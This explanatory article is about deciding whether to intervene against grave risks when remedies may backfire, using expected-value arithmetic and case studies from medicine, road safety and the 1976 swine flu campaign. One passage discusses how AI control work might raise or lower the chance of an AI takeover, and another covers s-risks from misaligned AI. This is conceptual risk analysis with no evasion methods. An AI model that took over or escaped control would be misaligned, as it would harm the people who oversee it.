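# Acting on a grave risk when the available interventions might make it worse

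## The decision and what the sign of an intervention means

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In one of its harder cases, everyone agrees that a danger is real and grave, but each available remedy might lower the danger, raise it, or do damage somewhere else. This case arises in medicine, in public policy and in work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a drug that cures patients who have a disease may poison those who do not. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Such research might work, but it might also draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or lead them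 to think the problem is closer to solved than it is.

High stakes are a reason to try something, but they also increase the harm if the attempt backfires. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* observes that setting back work on a problem is worse the more important the problem is, and that a single actor has more influence over the direction of a neglected field. Someone who discredits a young field of research, for example, may do far more harm than a novelist who loses some time writing books nobody will publish.

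The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its effect is good compared with a stated baseline, and negative if it is bad. The *baseline* is what would happen without the intervention. An intervention *backfires* when it has a negative effect on what its designers wanted to improve, or on the total outcome.

### Doing nothing has consequences too

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2017), define a baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". A baseline is easily mistaken for a description of the present, but the guidelines warn that the world will change even without the regulation, as the population grows or shrinks, technology advances and other rules come into force. An analyst who judges a rule by comparing pollution before and after it attributes the effects of these other changes to the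 rule.

Mistakes about the baseline can flip the sign. The 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm imagines a first-year medical student who comes across a badly injured pedestrian, announces a knowledge of first aid and sets to work. Everyone can see the student helping. But a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now holds back, and the patient gets a novice in place of a doctor. Against the injured person lying untended, the student's effect is good; against what would in fact have happened, it is bad. (The article adds that the ambulance is now free for somebody in a worse state, which might change the answer again.)

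The same goes for money and staff. A project that does some good can still have a negative sign if its donors would otherwise have funded something better. A claim about sign therefore means little without a stated baseline, because the same project can be better than nothing and worse than the obvious alternative.

Inaction, then, is one option among others, and it has effects too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats effects as differences between what follows from one act and what follows from another, either of which can be refraining. Greaves also notes that this makes ranking two acts more practical. Estimating the difference between their values is a much smaller task than estimating the value of each, because one can ignore whatever would happen either way.

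### Expected value and the break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. A programme would cut that chance to 8% if it works and raise it to 11% if it backfires. The possible benefit is therefore 2 percentage points (*points* from here on), and the possible harm is 1 point. Both are measured against the 10% risk that anyone who turns the programme down accepts.

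Nobody knows beforehand whether the programme will work. What people may have is a probability, and the standard way to use it is to calculate *expected value*: the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the formula as

E(f) = Σ p(ω) · f(ω)

where ω stands for a way the world might turn out, p(ω) for its probability and f(ω) for what the option yields there. If the programme has a 60% chance of working, its expected gain is

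0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

The programme lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.2%. This calculation assumes that every percentage point matters equally and that only the average matters, so someone who especially dreads making things worse would need a different formula.

An intervention with a positive expected gain can still turn out badly. Greaves distinguishes an act that is objectively better, because its consequences really are better, from one that is better in expectation, given what the agent has reason to believe. Only the second can guide a choice. In a case like this one, people may never find out whether the act was objectively better. If the programme goes ahead and no catastrophe follows, that was the likely result whether it worked (92%) or backfired (89%), so someone who was 60% confident that it worked should become no more than about 61% confident.

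How likely does success have to be? Write p for the chance that the programme works, b for the benefit if it does and h for the harm if it backfires. The expected gain is p·b − (1 − p)·h. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

p = h / (h + b)

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 2, this comes to 1/3. The programme lowers the expected risk if its chance of helping is above 1/3 and raises it if the chance is lower.

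The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the possible benefit and harm as well as their probabilities, so knowing that the programme will probably backfire, or probably work, is not enough to decide. At a 40% chance of success, the programme is more likely to backfire than to work, but its expected gain is still 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. If a backfire raised the probability of catastrophe to 15% rather than 11%, with everything else unchanged, the harm would be 5 points and the break-even probability of success would be 5/7, or about 71%. A programme with a 60% chance of success would then have an expected loss of 0.8 points.

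The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, both would grow tenfold and the break-even probability would not change. A graver risk therefore makes it more valuable to get the sign right, but does not by itself favour action over restraint. The baseline risk limits how large the harm and benefit can be. If it is 10%, a programme can lower the risk by at most 10 percentage points but could in principle raise it by 90. If it is 90%, the limits are reversed. This fits a remark in the 80,000 Hours article that unintended harm is a greater worry where things are already going unexpectedly well, because a random shock is then more likely to make them worse.

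Doctors have long reasoned in this way. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, between the two the doctor should test, and above the higher one the doctor should treat without testing. When there is no test, one threshold remains, which Djulbegovic et al. (2014) describe as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. If treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a harm H to one who does not, this threshold is H / (H + B), the same fraction as above. When the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is over 10%, even though many of the people treated will not be ill. Doctors can estimate B and H from the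 records of many earlier patients, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the 2 points and the 1 point are guesses.

### Three questions that are easily run together

The figure of 0.8 points measures only the programme's effect on this particular risk. Someone who calls an intervention "net positive" may mean that it lowers a particular risk, that it does more good than harm over the next few years or decades once its other effects are counted, or that its total consequences, for everyone it will ever affect, are good. An intervention can be net positive in any one of these senses but not in another.

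In the near-term case, if the programme does damage elsewhere that people judge to be as bad as 1 extra point of risk, whether or not it works, the expected gain of 0.8 becomes a loss of 0.2. The programme is then a bad idea even though it still makes the catastrophe less likely. The probability of success needed to break even rises from 1/3 to 2/3. How much damage of another kind equals a point of risk is a value judgement that no measurement could settle, and people who agree on every probability may disagree about it.

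The damage an intervention does elsewhere is often a second grave risk. DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on backfire in AI safety, includes an example from a November 2025 conversation between Rob Wiblin and the policy researcher Helen Toner. If only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, they can coordinate and governments can regulate them more easily, which may lower the chance that people lose control of the systems. But this also leaves enormous power in a few hands. Wiblin said that the verdict on a policy of concentrating AI development depends on the relative size of the two risks, and that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

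Two people can agree about what a policy does and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the total risk, because they start from different estimates of the risk it targets. Suppose a policy halves the risk of losing control but adds 1 percentage point to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50%, the policy removes 25 points of risk and adds 1. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the policy removes only 0.05 points and still adds 1. The two effects cancel out at a starting risk of 2%.

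Total consequences are even harder to judge. Greaves discusses charities that hand out insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria. The evidence that nets prevent children's deaths is fairly robust, and charity evaluators base their calculations on it. But a child who survives also affects the size of the population, and may later have children. Greaves argues that these further effects may well be larger than the benefit to the child, and that there are reasonable arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*. It does not change the first two answers about bednets.

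Karnofsky and Wiblin made much the same distinction in their interview. Wiblin thought that some technical safety work would most likely make no difference over the next 20 to 50 years, but that if it did, it was about 60% likely to help and 40% likely to hurt. For effects over billions of years, Wiblin thought 51/49 was more realistic. Karnofsky broadly accepted the 60/40 estimate for work of limited scope but thought even 51/49 was too hopeful, putting the chance of doing good barely above 50%. Karnofsky still recommends the work, arguing that a slight edge on what may be the most important event in human history is worth a great deal.

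The odds in that argument cover only whether the effect is good or bad, but the break-even formula also requires the sizes of the benefit and the harm. If the two are equal, 51/49 odds give an expected gain of 2% of either, which is still vast if the stakes are vast enough. If the harm is larger by even a twentieth, the gain turns into a loss. A chance of making no difference doesn't weaken the argument. A programme with a 6% chance of working, a 4% chance of backfiring and a 90% chance of doing nothing has a tenth of the expected gain in the running example, but the gain is still positive. The argument's weakest point is the 51% estimate, because an edge of one percentage point is useful only to somebody who can tell 51% from 49%.

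### When the evidence does not single out one probability

The running example assumed a 60% chance of success, but such a precise number may be impossible to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how likely it is that average surface temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, it is hard to say why it should not be 0.75001. We can justify an exact probability for a fair coin, but there may be no such justification for an untried programme against an unprecedented catastrophe, so a single figure implies more knowledge than anyone has.

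One alternative to a single probability assignment is a *set of probabilities*, which contains every assignment that a person's evidence leaves open. Philosophers call this set a representor or a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of it as a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion and the committee as a whole represents the person's state of belief. For example, suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

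Now suppose that the evidence about the programme places its chance of success somewhere between 20% and 70%, and goes no further. Each member of the committee works out an expected gain, and the results form a range:

- at 20%, 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points
- at 70%, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = +1.1 points

The sign of the expected gain is unsettled because the break-even probability of 1/3 lies inside the range. Had the evidence placed the chance of success between 40% and 70%, the expected gain would have run from +0.2 to +1.1 points, and every member would have agreed that the programme lowers the risk, though not by how much. Settling the sign requires enough evidence to put the whole range on one side of the break-even point, but not an exact probability.

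The evidence gave no reason to favour the middle of the range, 45%, so using it to calculate an expected gain of 0.35 points would bring back the false precision that the set was there to avoid. An open sign also differs from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them makes it the better choice, but a small improvement can leave an open sign unresolved. If the programme yielded a further 0.1 points whatever happens, the range would shift to between −0.3 and +1.2, which still includes zero.

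Not everyone accepts using a set of probabilities to represent ignorance. On the orthodox view, which Greaves takes seriously, a rational person settles on one probability by whatever means, and that probability determines the intervention's sign. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of AI safety work precisely enough to do this without an arbitrary choice. Existing rules for making decisions with a set of probabilities give conflicting recommendations.

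The decision-maker first has to trace the ways an intervention could backfire, then estimate whether it would raise or lower the risk, using trials where they exist and other methods where the catastrophe has never occurred. The next step is to assess the intervention's total consequences. Finally, the decision-maker has to choose, and may have to do so while the sign of the effect is still uncertain.

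## Tracing how an intervention could backfire

An intervention usually affects an outcome through several chains of cause and effect, and it backfires when the harmful chains outweigh the helpful ones. Drawing the chains as a causal diagram makes it easier to see where this could happen. An arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects, and a plus or minus on the arrow shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect.

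*Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) defines the signs strictly. An arrow from X to Y is positive if raising X never lowers Y, whatever the values of Y's other causes, and negative if raising X never raises Y. If raising X sometimes raises Y and sometimes lowers it, the arrow has no sign. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so two negative arrows cancel out. If any arrow has no sign, the path has no sign either.

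Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the example of someone deciding whether to have a flu shot. Two paths lead from the shot to the person's well-being:

- shot → (−) flu → (−) well-being, which is positive
- shot → (+) pain → (−) well-being, which is negative

The signs alone don't determine which path has the larger effect. Suppose that 10% of unvaccinated people catch flu, that the shot cuts this to 4%, and that each case takes away five good days. The first path then adds 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 good days per person. If the sore arm takes away 0.1 days, the shot adds 0.2 days overall. In a mild season, when only 2% of unvaccinated people would catch flu, an equally effective shot prevents 1.2 cases per hundred people, so the first path adds only 0.06 days. The total is now a loss of 0.04 days, although every arrow has kept its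 sign, because the harm is the same but there is less flu to prevent.

Something similar happens with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Flu vaccines may occasionally trigger it, but so may the flu they prevent. *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination* found that vaccination lowers a person's total risk of the syndrome under typical conditions, such as a flu season that infects more than 5% of people and a vaccine that is more than 60% effective.

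Knowing roughly how strong each influence is can sometimes be enough to settle the overall sign. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) marks each influence as strong or weak and lets strong influences override weak ones. Liu and Wellman put numbers on one part of the diagram at a time and stop as soon as the overall sign is clear. In their tests on random diagrams, this let them skip only about 15% to 30% of the variables that a full calculation has to work through.

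Applying the strict definition also reveals where a diagram was drawn carelessly. Few arrows in a diagram of a real policy would meet the requirement that the effect never go the other way. An arrow without a sign often combines two paths that nobody has separated yet. For example, a single arrow from the flu shot to well-being would hide the path through the sore arm.

### Side effects and lock-in: the 1976 swine flu campaign

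In January 1976 a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers were hospitalized or died, including one who died with pneumonia, and that the virus infected about 230. Nobody isolated it outside the base. But when officials had to decide in March whether to vaccinate the country, they had no evidence that a pandemic would or would not follow, as Walter Dowdle recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*.

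The memo that proposed mass vaccination argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This counts only the money an unnecessary campaign would waste and leaves out the possibility that the vaccine itself could make people ill, presumably because earlier flu vaccines had a good safety record. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome among the vaccinated. Officials stopped the campaign on December 16, and the pandemic never came.

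*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 patients who fell ill with the syndrome between October and January, 532 of them after a recent vaccination. Because some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway, the investigators compared vaccinated with unvaccinated adults and estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. A 2003 review described in CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* arrived at about the same figure. At that rate, vaccinating 45 million people would lead to roughly 450 extra cases. The field trials before the campaign were the largest ever for a flu vaccine and had found it safe, but a trial would have to vaccinate about 100,000 people to expect one extra case.

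The programme therefore caused some 450 cases of a serious disease and prevented no swine flu. Sencer and Millar reply that if the virus had spread, the protection would have outweighed this harm. They are not neutral, since Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and lost the post over the affair, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a pandemic would otherwise have killed one in 1,000 of the people vaccinated, and the vaccine would have prevented 60% of those deaths, saving 27,000 lives. Even if every case of Guillain-Barré counted as a death, the campaign would have been worth its side effects at any chance of a pandemic above 1.7%. If the pandemic would have killed one in 10,000, the break-even chance rises to 17%. These figures support vaccinating over doing nothing, but they do not show that it was better than making the vaccine and stockpiling it, as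 one government adviser proposed.

President Ford had announced the campaign in person, and Sencer and Millar conclude that making it a presidential initiative also made it harder to modify or stop. This is a mild case of *lock-in*, in which an intervention removes the means of correcting it. A law can lock in a mistake by creating an industry that depends on it, and a technical standard can do so by making every alternative incompatible. Lock-in may do no damage by itself, but it prolongs the damage from other paths.

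### When people feel protected

An intervention can backfire by changing the behaviour of the people it protects. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that there would be 20% more road deaths without these devices. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which offset the benefit almost completely. The rules might have saved some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Economists call this behaviour *risk compensation*.

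Later evidence suggests that the size of the offset varies widely. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use and deaths across American states in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and they found no significant sign that people who wore belts drove more carelessly. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering studied airbags and antilock brakes in a 2006 paper on the "offset hypothesis". They found that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. One plausible reason for the difference is that better brakes change how a car feels to drive, whereas people soon forget they are wearing a belt.

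If riskier behavior offsets only part of an intervention's benefit, the intervention is less useful but causes net harm only when people add more risk than it removes. Net harm is more likely for bystanders such as pedestrians, who bear the risk of faster driving without the protection of a seat belt. Critics of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, similarly fear that governments may do less to cut emissions if they feel protected.

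### Danger that moves elsewhere: road deaths after September 11

Avoiding one danger may expose people to another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Driving the same distance is far more dangerous, so if enough of them drove instead, more people would have died as a result.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, checked each link in this chain. Americans flew 20% fewer passenger miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, had been growing by 1% a year before the attacks but grew by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. For twelve months in a row, the number of fatal crashes was above the average for the same month in 1996–2000. After correcting slightly for a rise that had begun before September, Gigerenzer estimated 1,505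 extra fatal crashes and 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

Su and colleagues questioned the baseline in a reanalysis described by Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so the 2.9% rise in late 2001 was what the long trend would predict. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed it to stress making people drive badly. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant had risen by 27.2 miles in the months after the attacks, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths had gone up where people drove more, and not especially near New York. The state figures are better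 evidence for the middle link than the national totals, because stress and extra driving would predict deaths in different places.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. So there is fairly good evidence that this response increased road deaths, but the number remains uncertain by many hundreds.

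The effect also depended on what other transport people could use. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than their forecast and 10.6% more cycling. In the second half of that year, there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected, a rise of 15.4%, while casualties in cars did not increase. A diagram based on the American case would have wrongly predicted more driving and road deaths in Spain, and more casualties in cars rather than on bicycles in London.

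Fear may not have been the only reason for the switch. Daniel Simon, one of the three economists behind the higher estimate, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that they could not distinguish fear of flying from "the hassle of security". The security measures were themselves an intervention, and airports introduced them at different times, which allowed the same economists to measure the effect of baggage screening separately. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (2007) found that it reduced the number of passengers by about 6%. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) cites an estimate that airport delays and costs cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If that is right, the new procedures would have to prevent at least 500 terrorism deaths a year to avoid a net loss of life.

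### Rivals and crowding out

An intervention can backfire when other people deliberately act to counter it. A country that builds a missile defence may feel safer, but a rival who fears losing the ability to retaliate may build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union took this risk seriously enough to limit their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Whether a defence reduces or increases the danger depends on what the rival believes, so a purely defensive system can provoke the same response as an offensive one.

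Crowding out is harder to notice because the harm is the absence of something others would have done. It happened when the medical student kept a passer-by from calling an ambulance, and it happens when a research programme hires the people who would otherwise have found a better method. Drawing this path requires asking who would have acted instead and how well, and the path can be left out if nobody would have.

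### Whether the target is worth hitting

These examples mostly assume that the outcome at the end of the diagram is worth pursuing. DiGiovanni distinguishes doubt about whether an intervention moves its target in the intended direction from doubt about whether moving the target makes the world better overall. An intervention must pass both tests, and people can easily mistake passing one for passing both.

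DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which means keeping AI systems in check even if they do not share human aims. In one pair of calculations, the work cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points, but its total effect changes from good to bad when DiGiovanni assumes a much lower value for a future run by well-meaning people. In another pair, the assumed values stay fixed, and the total effect changes from good to bad because the work raises the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by the same amount. DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses, so the calculations show only that either uncertainty could reverse the verdict.

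MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, raised a related problem about s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. An AI that wiped out humanity but had no interest in conscious minds might create little suffering, whereas one that almost shared human values might create a great deal. A commenter, steve2152, compared this to a dartboard with a valuable bullseye, some areas with large negative scores, and a score of zero for missing the board. A player who would otherwise miss may do worse by improving a little. Steve2152 thought AI developers would hit the board anyway, so better aim would help. MichaelStJules was not convinced that better aim would help even if they did hit the board.

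### Looking for the missing paths

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a systematic search in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). Their *risk-risk analysis* names the *target risk* that a policy is meant to reduce, then looks for *countervailing risks* that the policy creates or increases. They sort these by who bears them and whether the harm is of the same kind:

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
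|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: travellers avoid a plane crash and die in a car | Risk substitution: a vaccine prevents flu but causes a nerve disease |
| **Other people** | Risk transfer: protected drivers hit more pedestrians | Risk transformation: a dam stops floods in a town but ruins fishing downstream |

The table is useful mainly because policy planners tend to focus on the top left corner, which covers the harm and the people they already have in mind. The analyst then has to compare the risks by size, likelihood, timing and number of people exposed. Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for options that reduce both risks, which can make the comparison unnecessary.

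Some omissions matter far more than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *crucial consideration* for an idea that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct our efforts, rather than just adjust it. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom imagines someone deciding whether to vote. Wanting the better candidate to win is a reason to vote, the tiny chance of changing the result is a reason not to bother, and the enormous consequences of a deciding vote are a reason to vote after all. Each consideration can reverse the conclusion drawn from the one before, and there may always be another that nobody has thought of. By this standard, Guillain-Barré syndrome was probably not a crucial consideration for the planners of 1976, since even a small chance of a severe pandemic outweighed it, but proof that the virus had died out would have been one.

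A team can search for such problems with a *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader explains the plan and asks everyone to imagine that it has failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team uses them to strengthen the plan. People find it easier to criticise a plan their colleagues support when they are asked to assume it has failed. To find ways an intervention could backfire, the team should also imagine that the plan achieved its immediate aim and still made things worse. Otherwise, the exercise will test only whether the plan would achieve that aim.

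None of these methods measures the harms it identifies, so a pre-mortem that produced ten small harms would look more alarming than one that produced a single large harm. In the running example, where the programme had an expected gain of 0.8 points, ten harms with an expected loss of 0.02 points each would take away only 0.2, while one harm with an expected loss of 1 point would make the programme's expected effect negative. Steve2152 made a similar point to MichaelStJules, arguing that only a comparably clear and specific harm should outweigh a clear benefit, just as a firefighter does not stop spraying a burning wall because something unforeseen might happen when it gets wet. Earlier in the exchange, MichaelStJules had warned that without strong feedback, people's judgements of such trade-offs may be fairly arbitrary or reflect what they want to believe.

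That warning is a reason to doubt the estimated size of both the harm and the supposedly clear benefit. Firefighters know what water does to fires because they have put out many of them. The planners in 1976 had years of experience with flu vaccines and still missed a harm that became visible only after millions of vaccinations. No list of the ways an intervention could backfire is complete, so a team that has found no serious harm may have overlooked one.

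## Estimating the sign from trials and observational data

A randomized trial can show that an intervention backfires even when nobody has thought of the reason. Chance decides who receives the intervention, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in other ways, and the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. If the treated group does worse by more than chance can explain, the intervention did harm.

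### Two interventions that trials showed to be harmful

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and they hoped the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept those who responded. These patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

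In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The comparison included only patients who had responded to the drugs, so a failure to suppress the extra beats is unlikely to explain the deaths.

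The other case comes from crime prevention. "Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, on prison visits, where inmates show them what life inside is like. *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials that compared such visits with doing nothing. The trials ran in eight American states between 1967 and 1992 and included 946 young people, almost all of them male.

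Seven of the trials had official records of later offences that the reviewers could combine. The visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the teenagers would offend without a visit, about 42% would offend after one, with an interval from 34% to 50%. Excluding one trial that had assigned its participants poorly reduced the odds ratio to 1.47, with the interval still just above 1, the value for no effect. The reviewers searched again in December 2011 and found no new trials, so the evidence is old, though it all comes from the kind of programme that agencies were still running.

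The heart trial's investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people, and researchers cannot tell from a count of later offences what the teenagers learned from their visit. Someone could decide whether to continue either intervention without knowing how it had its effect, but that knowledge would matter more to someone designing a replacement.

### When the stand-in improves and the outcome gets worse

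The extra heartbeats were a *surrogate outcome*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters, here survival. Surrogates save time because a doctor can count extra beats within a day, whereas counting deaths took some 1,500 patients and ten months. Before the trial, the case for the drugs rested on two correct claims, that the drugs reduce extra beats and that patients with fewer extra beats live longer, but the drugs still shortened lives.

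*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines this *surrogate paradox* in terms of average effects: the treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The simplest cause is a harmful path that bypasses the surrogate, as the sore arm bypassed flu in the earlier example. The paradox can also arise when the surrogate is only a symptom. If a scarred heart produces both extra beats and sudden death, removing the beats doesn't reduce the risk of sudden death, and any side effect of the drug then makes it harmful on balance.

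More surprisingly, the paradox can arise when the treatment works only through the surrogate and the surrogate really does affect the outcome. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, and the surrogate is a score that doctors want to raise:

- In type A patients the treatment raises the score by 3, but each extra unit costs them a week of life.
- In type B patients the treatment lowers the score by 1, and each extra unit would have given them two more weeks.

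The treatment raises the score by 1 on average, and each extra unit adds half a week of life on average. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted gain of half a week, but type A patients lose three weeks and type B patients lose two. The error comes from an unmeasured difference between patients, and *Novel Criteria* traces the paradox to unmeasured factors of this kind. They can cause it even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

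Statisticians have looked for conditions that would make a surrogate safe. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that together rule the paradox out, where a higher value of the surrogate is better:

- Within each group, people with higher values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of values upwards, or at least never downwards.
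- Among people with the same value, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

If the heart drugs met the first two conditions, as they seem to have done, they must have broken the last one. Checking that condition requires data on how long treated people live, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) adds that a treatment can fail these conditions without doing harm, and that meeting them in one study guards against the paradox in the next only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, using several past studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one. This helps with a new drug from a well-studied class, but it offers little for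 the first drug in a class.

### Significant results that point the wrong way

A study that measures the right outcome can still get the sign wrong by chance. Researchers usually call an estimate *statistically significant* if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, where the *standard error* is the typical size of the error due to chance. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed that a significant estimate from a small study of a small effect often doesn't settle the effect's direction, although many readers assume it does. They call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a *Type S error*.

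Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3, so it was statistically significant. But earlier research on births had found that most influences change the share of girls by about one percentage point at most, and they expected any real effect of looks to be far smaller than that.

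Suppose the true difference is 0.1 percentage points. With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate is significant only if it is above 6.5 or below −6.5. There is a 2.7% chance of a significant positive estimate and a 2.3% chance of a significant negative one, so 46% of significant estimates would have the wrong sign. Significant estimates would also exaggerate the size of the effect by a factor of 77 on average. If the true difference is 0.3 points, roughly 40% of significant estimates would have the wrong sign. If it is 1 point, which Gelman and Carlin considered implausibly large, 19% still would.

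The general formula, for a true effect D greater than zero and a standard error s, is

P(wrong sign, given significance) = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / [Φ(−1.96 − D/s) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Everything depends on the ratio D/s. When the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, a study has an 80% chance of finding a significant result, and only about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin found that sign errors become a serious problem when the chance of significance, which statisticians call *power*, drops below 10%.

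The heart trial was very unlikely to get the sign wrong. Its estimate of 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients had a standard error of about 1.2. Even if the true harm was only 2 extra deaths per hundred, a significant result from a trial of that size would have the wrong sign only about once in 2,500 times.

Small changes in a risk are much harder to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 people in each group. Researchers cannot collect a sample like this for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

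D has to come from outside the study, because a small study's own significant estimate is almost certainly too large. The calculation is therefore only as good as the guess about D. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the approach is less useful than its popularity suggests, and that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds the smallest one worth caring about. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman himself says that people who don't summarize their results by statistical significance have little direct use for these calculations. Both points concern how scientists should design and report their studies. The arithmetic is still correct, and readers still need it to judge whether to trust the direction of a small published study's estimate.

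### What data can establish without assumptions

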